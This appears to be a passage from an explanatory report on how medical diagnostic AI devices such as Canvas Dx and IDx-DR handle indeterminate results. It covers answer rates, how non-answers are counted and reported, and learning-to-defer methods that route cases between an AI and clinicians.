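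Seven of the paper's 20 authors worked for Cognoa. This is unlikely to have affected the counts, because the study used independent specialists who did not know the device's output. It may have affected the interpretation, such as the emphasis on the 91% figure.

### A higher answer rate in later use

In *An analysis of the real world performance* (2025), Salomon, Heinz and colleagues examined the first 254 prescriptions after authorisation that had complete inputs. The device gave a positive or negative result to 160 children, or 63.0%, twice the rate in the trial. Two of the four authors worked for Cognoa, and a third was a co-founder who sat on the board and owned shares.

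Two smaller studies also found higher answer rates. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues) followed 80 children assessed by trained primary care doctors in a programme run from the University of Missouri. Cognoa sponsored the study and employed four of the authors, although an independent third party analysed the data. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) tested the device on 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. None of the three authors lists a Cognoa affiliation.

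| Setting | Children | Autism prevalence | Answer rate | Answer rate, autistic children | Answer rate, other children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 425 | 28.7% | 31.8% | 52% | 23% |
| Missouri primary care | 80 | 60.0% | 52.5% | 83% | 6% |
| First 254 prescriptions | 254 | 54.7% | 63.0% | 80% | 43% |
| Washington specialist clinic | 28 | 67.9% | 78.6% | 89% | 56% |

Part of the increase occurred because autism was much more common in all three later groups than in the trial, and the device answers more often for autistic children. If the device had kept the trial's answer rates for autistic and other children while prevalence rose to 54.7%, the overall rate would have been 39%. Prevalence would account for about 8 of the 31 percentage points between the trial and later use. Applying the trial's prevalence to the later answer rates instead gives 53%, which attributes about 10 points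 to prevalence. Either way, most of the increase must have another cause.

Changed thresholds are an obvious possible explanation. Sohl and colleagues report that Cognoa updated the thresholds after their study ended to reduce the number of indeterminate results. But Salomon and colleagues do not say whether the thresholds for their 254 children differed from those in the trial, and the timing doesn't show whether they did. In spring 2025, Cognoa still described Canvas Dx to the FDA as identical to the device authorised in 2021, and the analysis of the first 254 prescriptions came out that August.

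The Missouri study suggests that thresholds are not the whole explanation. Doctors there finished collecting data in November 2023, before the update that Sohl and colleagues describe, and 83% of the autistic children still received an answer. Those children may have had more obvious symptoms than the autistic children in the trial. Only 6% of the children without autism received an answer in Missouri, compared with 43% of those among the first 254 prescriptions. Raising the lower threshold, which lets more children test negative, would produce that difference, but so would a different mix of children.

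The diagnoses in these studies are also less independent than those in the trial. In Missouri, doctors saw the device's output before they made the final diagnosis. They agreed with all 42 positive and negative results, but only two of those were negative, so the reported negative predictive value of 100% is based on two children. The Washington specialists also knew the output. The specialists in Salomon and colleagues' study did not, but they worked from the same videos and questionnaires as the device and did not examine the children. The reference standard therefore lacked any information missing from those inputs.

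The positive predictive value rose from 81% in the trial to 92% in the first 254 prescriptions. Nearly all of this gain came from a higher share of autistic children among those who received a determinate result, which was 69%, compared with 47% in the trial. The device's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, and applying the trial's values to the later group gives a positive predictive value of 91%.

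### Dividing the indeterminate band

Cognoa later divided indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism, which gives the clinician more information than a single label. Resnik and colleagues report that in the company's development data, specialists diagnosed autism in 5% of the low group, 25% of the moderate group and 35% of the high group, so even a child with a "high" result was probably not autistic.

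The same labels can correspond to a different probability of autism where autism is more common. Among the first 254 prescriptions, the shares of children with autism in the three groups were 12.5%, 32.6% and 56.3%. Salomon and colleagues used the same children's diagnoses to set the boundaries between the groups, which exaggerates how well the groups separate. The higher prevalence probably also raised all three figures. To use the categories, a clinician would need to know how common autism is among the children at their clinic.

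Salomon and colleagues had a final diagnosis from the prescribing clinician for 39 children in the indeterminate band, and it matched the specialist panel's in 30 cases. In six of the nine disagreements, the clinician diagnosed autism and the panel did not. The panel never met the children, so the clinician may sometimes have been right.

In Missouri, four of seven doctors said they were unlikely to recommend the device across the board as a substitute for further direct observation when the result was indeterminate. The version they used lacked the detailed report Cognoa has since added, which links the child's behaviour to the diagnostic criteria for autism.

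### What happens when the thresholds move

Salomon and colleagues recalculated the results for their 254 children with wider and narrower indeterminate bands. The device made no errors when the band was so wide that only about 21% of children received an answer. When a narrower band raised that share to about 81%, the device made considerably more errors than at the thresholds in use.

| | Thresholds in use | Narrower band |
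|---|---|---|
| Correct positive | 110 | 120 |
| False positive | 9 | 22 |
| Correct negative | 40 | 59 |
| False negative | 1 | 4 |
| Indeterminate | 94 | 49 |

With the narrower band, positive results would be right 85% of the time and negative results 94% of the time, still well above the trial's goals. But of the 45 additional children who would get an answer, 16 would get a wrong one. That is an error rate of 36%, compared with 6% among the 160 who already had an answer. The overall figures stay high because the newly answered children are a minority. Using the invented costs from earlier, the 13 extra false alarms and three extra missed cases would total 215, compared with 45 for referring all 45 children. The costs for autism are different, and false alarms may do less harm than usual. The FDA noted that children wrongly identified as autistic might still benefit from treatment, and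 all 15 such children in the trial had another developmental or behavioural condition.

Salomon and colleagues describe the thresholds in use as the point where all accuracy measures are highest. Their results contradict this, since all four measures reach 100% at an answer rate of 21%. They also report that the answer rate could rise to 72% without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. With so few negative results in the sample, a real loss could easily go undetected.

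In April 2025 the FDA cleared a predetermined change control plan for Canvas Dx, so Cognoa can now make this kind of change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes such plans, which allow a manufacturer to make specified changes without a new submission. According to the FDA's clearance file (2025), Cognoa may adjust the thresholds, retrain the model on new data, or add questions about behaviour to the existing questionnaires. The company must test each change under an agreed protocol. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

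According to the file, the purpose of moving the thresholds is to raise the answer rate while predictive values stay the same or improve. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for the clearance. The file lists the 2021 trial results as the initial performance thresholds, which the company is to update as the algorithm improves, but the public summary does not include the minimums that apply after a change. It also misprints the confidence interval for the trial's answer rate of 31.76% as 63.58% to 87.67%. The interval calculated from the trial data is about 27% to 36%.

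Holding predictive values steady is a weak safeguard if the company checks them in a group where autism is common. The narrower band in the table has a positive predictive value of 85% in a group where 55% of the children are autistic. If autistic and non-autistic children each scored as they did in that group, but the prevalence were 29%, as in the trial, the value would be about 65%, the minimum that the company and the FDA had agreed for the trial. The same calculation for the thresholds in use gives 80%, almost exactly the trial's result. A plan that also required minimum sensitivity and specificity, or that fixed the prevalence used to calculate predictive values, would be harder to satisfy just by testing children who are more likely to be autistic.

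## Counting and reporting the patients who got no answer

The sensitivity of Canvas Dx in its trial of 425 children depends on how researchers count the 58 autistic children who got no result. Leaving them out gives 98%, counting them as missed gives 52%, and counting them as referred for further assessment gives 99%. Each figure is useful, but a reader who sees only one cannot work out the others.

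### A third row in the table

Accuracy studies usually sort patients into a two-by-two table by whether they test positive or negative and whether they have the disease, which leaves no place for patients with no result. In 1986, Begg, Greenes and Iglewicz examined how uninterpretable results affect the assessment of a test. A year later, Simel, Feussner and colleagues proposed adding a third row to the table for all results that are neither positive nor negative.

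According to Shinkins and colleagues, Simel's group put uninterpretable results in this row, along with results that are indeterminate in the narrow sense, meaning their likelihood ratio is about 1. The row also includes intermediate results, which shift the doctor's estimate a little because their likelihood ratio lies between those of a negative and a positive result. Canvas Dx's "No Result" is intermediate under that scheme because its likelihood ratio is 0.62.

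Shinkins and colleagues would limit the table to valid results and report uninterpretable and missing ones separately, with their causes. But a patient with a blurred photograph goes home without a diagnosis, just like one whose score fell in the middle band, so a table that leaves out blurred photographs understates the workload. A separate row for each reason would keep the types of result distinct and show the full workload, as long as researchers split every row into patients with and without the disease.

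In 2012 Schuetz and colleagues applied the third row to studies comparing coronary CT angiography, a scan of the heart's arteries, with invasive angiography, in which doctors inject dye through a catheter. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers usually excluded the parts of a scan they could not evaluate, or treated them all as positive or all as negative, which can make the scan look more accurate than it is. Twenty-six studies had enough detail to build three-row tables. With those tables, the pooled sensitivity fell from 98.2% to 92.7%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive scan fell from 9.1 to 4.4. For a patient with an even chance of disease before the scan, a positive result would then mean an 81% chance of disease instead of 90%.

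They called their approach "intention to diagnose", after the intention-to-treat analysis of drug trials, which keeps patients in their original group even if they stop taking the drug.

### Five counts from one trial

The Canvas Dx trial shows how far the choice can move the figures, because 290 of its 425 children got no result.

| Treatment of the 290 children | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
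| Left out | 98.4% (63 of 64) | 78.9% (56 of 71) |
| Negative | 51.6% (63 of 122) | 95.0% (288 of 303) |
| Positive | 99.2% (121 of 122) | 18.5% (56 of 303) |
| Always wrong | 51.6% (63 of 122) | 18.5% (56 of 303) |
| Always right | 99.2% (121 of 122) | 95.0% (288 of 303) |

When the 290 children who got no result are left out, sensitivity and specificity measure how well the device separates autistic children from others when it gives a result. The FDA's summary, transcribed by Innolitics, reports them this way, with the "No Result" rate beside them. These figures don't measure how the device would perform on the other two-thirds of children.

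If doctors took "No Result" as reassurance, it would in effect count as a negative result. Specificity would be high, at 95%, but the doctors would miss 59 of the 122 autistic children. The share of negative results that are correct would fall from 98% to 83%, below the trial's required minimum of 85%.

The third row of the table shows a more practical case, in which every child whom the device does not clear goes on to a specialist. This is close to the device's label, which suggests further standardised testing, especially when the result is neither positive nor negative. Only one autistic child would miss the specialist assessment. The device would spare 57 of the 425 children a specialist visit, but the other 368 would still need one, and 33% of them would be autistic, compared with 29% of the whole group before the test. These figures don't account for children whom a family doctor might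 diagnose from a positive result without a specialist.

Treating every non-answer as an error measures how often families got a correct answer from the device itself. The device gave a correct answer for 119 of the 425 children, or 28%, although it was right for 88% of the children it answered. Shinkins and colleagues call the lower figure the test's "effectiveness". The EQUATOR Network's guidance on STARD calls this way of counting a worst-case scenario and illustrates it with a study of imaging for appendicitis in children, which counted an indeterminate scan as negative if the child had appendicitis and as positive if the child did not. Doctors could not consistently make both errors without already knowing the diagnosis, so the worst case is a lower bound on accuracy. The best case, in the last row of the table, is an upper bound.

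For Canvas Dx, the bounds on sensitivity are 48 percentage points apart. The 95% confidence interval for the reported sensitivity of 98.4% is much narrower, from 92% to 100%, because it reflects only sampling error among the 64 autistic children who got an answer and leaves out the other 58. It therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about the device's overall performance.

Shinkins and colleagues recommend counting inconclusive results according to how doctors will use the test. In their example, CT urography would replace flexible cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a thin camera. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a rigid cystoscopy, so their scans should count as positive. Counting these scans as positive instead of leaving them out barely changes sensitivity, from 94% to 95%, but lowers specificity from 100% to 83% and the share of positive results that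 are correct from 99% to 58%. Graded labels raise the same problem. They cite a study of MRI scans for torn knee cartilage in which specificity ranged from 94% to 47% depending on which of five grades counted as positive.

Two short formulas connect these figures:

- Sensitivity with non-answers as misses = sensitivity among answered cases × answer rate among people with the disease.
- Specificity with non-answers as referrals = specificity among answered cases × answer rate among people without the disease.

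For Canvas Dx, the first formula gives 98.4% × 52.5% = 51.6%, and the second gives 78.9% × 23.4% = 18.5%. Both formulas need a separate answer rate for each group. Using the overall rate of 31.8% in both would give 31%, which is well below the correct figure, and 25%, which is well above it.

The share of children who got an answer also depends on the starting group. The 425 children exclude 160 who had complete device inputs but no full specialist evaluation. If the device gave a positive or negative result as often for those 160 as for the 425, about 186 (26%) of the 711 families who began the process got one. Some families may have dropped out because the trial itself was too demanding, so the percentage could be higher in ordinary use. Shinkins and colleagues ask researchers to show the whole path in a flowchart that begins with everyone eligible, and the FDA's summary of the trial has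 a chart that starts with the 711 families.

### A likelihood ratio for each result

A doctor who receives a "No Result" needs to know what it means for the child she is treating. She can learn this from a likelihood ratio for each row, but not from any of the five counts.

| Result | Share of autistic children | Share of other children | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 51.6% | 5.0% | 10.4 |
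| No Result | 47.5% | 76.6% | 0.62 |
| Negative | 0.8% | 18.5% | 0.04 |

To use the table, the doctor converts her initial estimate into odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts the result back to a probability. A 29% chance of autism equals odds of about 0.40 to 1. A positive result multiplies the odds by 10.4, which gives 4.2 to 1, or 81%. The same steps produce the 20% given earlier for a "No Result".

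Leaving out the children without a result would have made the device's positive results look less informative than they are, and its negative results more informative. Among the children who got a result, 98.4% of those with autism and 21.1% of the others tested positive, a likelihood ratio of only 4.7. A doctor who applied this ratio to an initial estimate of 29% would arrive at a 65% chance of autism instead of 81%. The smaller ratio is correct only if she starts from the 47% prevalence among children who got a result, but she cannot know before the test whether her patient will get one. After a negative result, the ratio calculated without the excluded children, 0.02, would give her a 0.8% chance of autism, about half the true figure of 1.8%.

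When a test produces a continuous score, researchers can divide the scores into bands and calculate a likelihood ratio for each. Shinkins and colleagues favour this because it preserves more of the information in the score and depends less on the mix of patients in the study. Cognoa divides indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism, and in the first 254 prescriptions the ratios for these bands were about 0.12, 0.40 and 1.07. A "low" result was therefore strong evidence against autism. A "high" result told clinicians almost nothing new, since 56% of the children in that band were autistic, compared with 55% of the whole group. The researchers set the bands using the same children, so the ratios would probably be closer together in a new group.

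### Unreadable photographs and missing reference diagnoses

How patients without a result are counted matters much less for IDx-DR, because it gave a result to nearly every patient in its trial. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' transcript, 10 of the 38 patients with unreadable photographs had more than mild retinopathy.

| Treatment of the 38 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
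| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Negative | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 90.0% (584 of 649) |
| Positive | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 85.7% (556 of 649) |

The trial set performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Counting unreadable photographs as missed disease would have put sensitivity at 83.2%, below its threshold. When they are counted as referrals, both sensitivity and specificity meet their thresholds. Counting them as referrals is fair for a practice that follows the label and retests or refers these patients. For a practice that sends them home without an appointment, 83.2% is closer to the actual sensitivity.

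The summary also gives a count of 33 patients without a result. Using that count would not change these sensitivity figures, as long as ten of the 33 had the disease. It would raise the likelihood ratio for an unreadable photograph from 1.1, with 38 patients, to 1.3. The ratio in the larger Karlsburg study is also 1.3, though its patients without a result include some whom staff could not photograph at all. These ratios are all close to 1, so a failed photograph on its own barely changes the chance of retinopathy.

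The FDA's summary includes a worst-case calculation, but it covers a different group, 35 patients for whom the reading centre had not completed a reference grading. If all 35 had the disease, sensitivity would be 80.7%. This corresponds to 188 of 233 patients, which implies that IDx-DR had flagged 15 of the 35. The calculation tests how much the missing gradings could have inflated sensitivity, but it leaves out the patients whose photographs IDx-DR could not read. Ten of those patients had the disease, and also counting them as misses would lower sensitivity to 77.4% (188 of 243).

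This combined figure is a deliberate worst case. Only 24% of the patients with a complete analysis had the disease, so it is very unlikely that all 35 ungraded patients did. But a study can lose patients on both sides of the comparison, and a worst-case figure is informative only if readers know which losses it includes.

### What researchers and manufacturers have to report

STARD asks authors to state how they handled indeterminate results, both from the test under study and from the reference standard. The EQUATOR Network's explanation encourages them to give numbers and reasons but does not prescribe a method. It lists ignoring indeterminate results as an option, but warns that this can bias accuracy estimates if the results do not occur at random. Researchers can therefore exclude every patient without an answer, state this in one sentence and still comply with this STARD item.

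A version for AI followed in September 2025, when Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published STARD-AI in *Nature Medicine* (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental imaging, STARD-AI keeps the original's core principles and adds recommendations on matters such as data origin, image labelling and fairness. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* cautions that the checklist has grown long enough to put authors off, and that it will improve reporting only if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

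CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, covers randomised trials in which AI is part of patients' care. It recommends that authors describe how they assessed and handled poor-quality or unavailable input data. This clearly applies to a blurred photograph, but less clearly to a good recording whose score falls between two thresholds, because nothing is wrong with the input.

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) tells manufacturers that discarding equivocal results, meaning any that are neither positive nor negative, is an inappropriate statistical practice. One way to include them is to report accuracy twice, first counting equivocal results as positive and then as negative. For Canvas Dx, sensitivity would be 99.2% and specificity 18.5% under the first method, and 51.6% and 95.0% under the second. The guidance also recommends stating how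 many people the investigators planned to test, tested, analysed and omitted, and breaking down the equivocal results by reference diagnosis.

The Canvas Dx summary follows part of this advice. It divides the 290 children who got no answer into 58 who are autistic and 232 who are not, which makes the calculations above possible, but its accuracy table covers only the children who got an answer. The guidance is not binding, so it did not oblige the company or the agency to do more. Its stated scope is 510(k) submissions and premarket approval, the stricter route for the highest-risk devices, and does not mention the De Novo route that Canvas Dx took. The guidance also states that a test with a third possible result is not strictly a positive-or-negative test, so its formulas do not directly apply, and it recommends consulting the agency's statisticians.

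The binding duties are in the "special controls", the conditions the FDA attaches to a category of device. For retinal software, they require a label that summarises clinical performance for each output, with confidence intervals, in addition to the accuracy figures mentioned earlier. For autism diagnosis aids, they require the manufacturer to evaluate sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, and the label must explain every output and how the company chose the cut-off values. Neither set mentions the answer rate by name. The Canvas Dx trial had to measure the share of children without a result, but the rule for later devices in the category does not require this. The FDA could still ask for the figure during its review.

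These are all reporting duties, and none limits how often a device may fail to answer. The closest thing to a limit in either summary is a target in the usability testing of IDx-DR. The manufacturer aimed to show that people with no eye photography experience could capture four adequate images from at least 80% of patients who completed the imaging protocol. The trial reached 96%. The target came from the company's own test plan and is not in the special controls, so a competitor would not automatically have to meet it.

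A legal maximum on the share of indeterminate results could lead to more wrong answers, because a company can always raise its answer rate by narrowing the indeterminate band. With a narrower band, Canvas Dx gave answers to 45 more children, and 16 of those answers were wrong. Publishing the full table avoids this risk. It takes almost no extra work, since the investigators already have the counts, and it lets a clinic judge whether it could handle the referrals.

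### What published studies leave out

Shinkins and colleagues carried out the broadest audit of this kind of reporting, although it predates most diagnostic AI. They collected 22 systematic reviews that had checked a total of 1,156 studies against the original STARD checklist. Only 400 studies (35%) explicitly reported uninterpretable, indeterminate, intermediate or missing results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers probably interpreted the checklist item differently.

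Studies of medical AI show similar gaps. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) pooled reviews that had applied CLAIM, a 42-item reporting checklist from 2020. Across 421 studies, the median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Each of these was missing from at least half of the studies: an account of how missing data were handled, the flow of participants through the study, and an analysis of the cases the software got wrong. Reporting of participant flow improved over the years. Missing data can include more than non-answers, but if a paper gives no participant count, readers cannot tell how many patients the software failed to answer.

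*Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined reviewers' ratings of AI studies on QUADAS-2, a tool for judging the risk of bias in accuracy studies. One of the tool's four parts, "flow and timing", covers whether the analysis included all patients. Reviewers had rated 157 of 423 AI studies (37%) as having a high or unclear risk of bias in this part. Among studies of photographic images, which include retinal photographs, "flow and timing" had the most "unclear" ratings of the four parts. The rating also depends on the interval between the test and the reference diagnosis, so it cannot be used to count how many of the 157 studies had left out patients who got no answer from the AI.

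Randomised trials do better overall. Reviewers who checked 65 trials of medical AI against CONSORT-AI found that the median trial met 90% of the items, although only ten trials reported using the guideline. The handling of poor-quality inputs was among the less well reported items. The reviewers disagreed over whether some trials had described it, because it overlaps with an item on which inputs were eligible. They also suggested that the item may not suit software that automatically skips data it cannot process, as some endoscopy systems do. But for counting non-answers, the item matters most with such software, because a doctor may not notice that part of an examination went unanalysed.

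*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy figures for IDx-DR that leave out the patients whose photographs the software couldn't read. The study reviewed the results of 1,350 patients at an eye hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland. The software rejected the photographs of 209 patients (15.5%), even though the hospital had already kept people with known corneal or lens defects out of the screening programme. The researchers excluded those 209 patients. Among the remaining 1,141, the software found no retinopathy in 795, and two retinal specialists agreed in every case. It flagged the other 346, of whom 127 had retinopathy according to the specialists. Its sensitivity for any retinopathy was therefore 100% and its specificity 78%.

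Excluding patients whose photographs were rejected does not weaken the finding about negative results, because these patients never receive a negative result. But it may overstate sensitivity. The paper does not give the specialists' diagnoses for the 209 excluded patients. If retinopathy was as common among them as among the rest, about 23 of them had it, and counting these as missed would lower sensitivity from 100% to about 85%. Sensitivity would stay at 100% if none of the 209 had it and fall to 38% if all did. If the hospital had sent all 209 to a specialist, 41% of all patients would have needed one, compared with 30% of those with a result.

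Riotto and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians would have to review the excluded patients in practice. They also write that the software produced no false negatives among the 1,350 patients, but the analysis covered only 1,141. Anyone who quotes that sentence will overstate the number of patients the software assessed by 209.

Exclusions can also distort a comparison between two devices. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) compared IDx-DR with RetCAD on photographs from clinics in Poland. It left out 107 patients for insufficient image quality: 84 because of IDx-DR's quality check, 21 because of RetCAD's and two because of the human graders. Among the remaining 758, IDx-DR detected 99% of referable retinopathy with a specificity of 69%, while RetCAD detected 89% with a specificity of 95%. The screening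 programme had kept only photographs that passed IDx-DR's check, so Grzybowski and colleagues say they could not fairly compare how the two systems handle poor images. A clinic choosing between the systems on the Polish figures alone would miss one of the largest differences found in Karlsburg, where RetCAD scored 473 people for whom IDx-DR gave no result.

A manufacturer that reports its answer rate can still report it incorrectly. The 2025 FDA clearance file for Canvas Dx gives the interval for the answer rate as 63.58% to 87.67%, which seems to be a copying error. In the FDA's 2021 summary, 63.58% is the lower limit for the share of children without a result, and 87.67% is the upper limit for specificity. The other four intervals in the 2025 file match the 2021 summary.

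## Rules that learn when a clinician will do better

A confidence threshold refers the cases on which the AI is least certain. It doesn't account for whether the clinician would do better on them, because a rule such as Chow's assigns every referral the same penalty. In the invented example below, a rule that refers any case in which the AI is less than 80% confident makes the wrong choice for both patients.

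| Patient | Chance the AI is right | Chance the clinician is right | Threshold rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | Refer | Keep |
| B | 90% | 97% | Keep | Refer |

On average, the threshold rule gets 1.40 of the two diagnoses right (0.50 + 0.90). The clinician alone would get 1.47 right and the AI alone 1.50, so the rule does worse than either alone. Referring the other patient to the clinician instead would get 1.57 right.

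*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives an example from skin cancer. An AI may be poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but it should answer despite its uncertainty if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

### Training the AI and the deferral rule together

Madras and colleagues called their approach "learning to defer". Developers train the model to minimise the errors of the whole system, including the clinician's errors on referred cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put this into a simple loss. For each past case, let y be the true diagnosis, m the clinician's decision and h the AI's diagnosis. Let r be 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 if the AI keeps it. The loss is the average over all cases of:

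(1 − r) × [1 if h is wrong, otherwise 0] + r × [1 if m is wrong, otherwise 0]

The loss includes only errors made by whoever decides the case, whether the AI or the clinician. The best possible rule therefore defers whenever the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best guess. Developers can add a penalty for the clinician's time, so that the rule defers only if the expected gain outweighs it.

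For each case, the training data must contain the image or other input, the true diagnosis and the clinician's decision. The true diagnosis has to come from a source other than that decision, such as a biopsy. If the hospital used the same clinician's reading as the truth, the clinician would appear infallible and the rule would learn to defer every case.

Standard training improves a model through many small adjustments, which doesn't work well with a loss that counts errors. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as an additional answer the model can give. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct diagnosis and, if the clinician was right, to "defer". Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of disease and the clinician is right about such patients 90% of the time. A perfectly trained model would give 37% to "disease", 16% to "no disease" and 47% to "defer",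 so it would defer because that answer has the highest probability. If the clinician were right only 60% of the time, "disease" would get 44% and "defer" 38%, and the AI would make the diagnosis itself.

Training the AI and the deferral rule together helps most when the model is too simple, or the data too scarce, for the AI to do well on every case. Suppose there are two groups of patients, a clinician is excellent with one of them, and the AI cannot fit both. If the AI is trained alone, it compromises and does badly on both groups. Training it with the deferral rule lets it specialise in the group the clinician finds harder. In 200 trials with artificial data of this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. Hospitals rarely have a clinician's decision for every image, but Mozannar and Sontag also show how to train a second model to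 predict where the clinician would have erred on the images that lack one.

Most of this early evidence relies on simulated experts. Madras and colleagues trained a second model to stand in for the human decision-maker. In one test, which used health insurance records, they reversed 30% of its decisions about men. The model that had learned to defer then referred more of the women's cases and fewer of the men's. Mozannar and Sontag also simulated the experts in their chest X-ray tests. Real clinicians' mistakes may follow less obvious patterns, which would be harder for a model to learn.

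### How CoDoC chooses between an AI and a clinician

Hospitals usually cannot retrain the diagnostic AI they buy. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) for this situation. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC leaves the AI unchanged and adds a small deferral model on top:

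1. Developers collect past cases for which they have the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. The deferral model does not use the image.
2. They set the score above which the AI's result counts as positive, and decide how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity.
3. For each score, the software estimates how much accuracy would gain or lose if the clinician decided instead of the AI. The result is called the advantage function.
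4. CoDoC defers new cases whose scores fall where the advantage is positive, and the AI's result stands for all others.

The AI calls every patient who scores below the cut-off negative. A clinician who takes over can catch some of the disease the AI missed but will also flag some healthy people. Above the cut-off, the clinician can correct false positives but may also dismiss real disease. The advantage function weighs these gains and losses at each score.

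When few past patients had the disease, many pairs of thresholds may work equally well on the past cases, and some will do badly on new ones. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which leaves a single best deferral band. This smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets compared with simply searching for the best thresholds, but it helped in a US mammography dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

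### Results in mammography and tuberculosis

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from the UK and the US and on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Setting | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammography, set for sensitivity | 71.0% / 95.1% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| UK mammography, set for specificity | 68.3% / 96.9% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
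| US mammography (New York) | 96.7% / 90.9% | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% |
| Tuberculosis, AI system 3 | 89.2% / 67.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% |
| Tuberculosis, AI system 5 | 91.8% / 71.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. For the results in the table, CoDoC deferred cases to this full process. It reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and when set for specificity it found about as many cancers as double reading. The paper's headline figure is a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

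The researchers also tested deferral to a single reader. They describe one version as more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was slightly higher, at 96.5%, but its sensitivity was lower, at 64.4% compared with 67.6%, so it missed about 13 more cancers in this test. In their statistical test, the researchers counted a loss of less than five percentage points as "non-inferior", a margin that a screening programme might not accept.

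In New York, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity and cut their readings by 53%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain. The 6.4-point gain in specificity shown in the table is much more certain because it is based on thousands of women without cancer.

The Bangladeshi data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka. A radiologist or an AI used the chest X-ray to decide who needed a sputum test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial AI systems, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. It did not significantly improve the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. To test whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten separate deferral bands and tuned them on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely beat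 the AI alone. A clinic could run the same check before paying radiologists to read cases that the AI handles better.

All of these results come from simulations on past cases. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" and say it did not take place in real clinical settings. The researchers used clinicians' recorded decisions and assumed they would have been the same after a deferral. Clinicians might have decided differently if they had known that the AI had deferred the case, or if they had seen only difficult cases all day.

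Other researchers have since applied the idea to staging liver scarring. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI was better at recognising early scarring. Combining them reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%. There is also prospective evidence for a simpler arrangement, in which radiologists do not read mammograms that the AI classes as low risk. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a Spanish study of this arrangement in 31,301 women, though the study did not test CoDoC.

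### Deferring with the AI's advice

A deferral rule can also decide whether the clinician should see the AI's output. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes a rule with three options: let the AI answer, ask a radiologist who can't see the AI's output, or ask one who can. Seeing the output improves some readings and worsens others, so the rule should show it only where it helps.

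Researchers used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance, and limited the analysis to the 14 findings that the AI also assessed. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the radiologists' answers and treated them as if they came from a single reader.

| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with guidance |
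|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324 X-rays with real readings | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On the real readings, the guided rule deferred 38.2% of cases and made about two-thirds fewer errors than the best single option. Ordinary deferral, with no option to show advice, brought no improvement. The other two datasets are weaker evidence because they contain no readings made with AI assistance. The researchers created the AI's and the assisted readers' answers by changing correct answers at a different rate for each finding, and a rule that can identify the finding can exploit that pattern.

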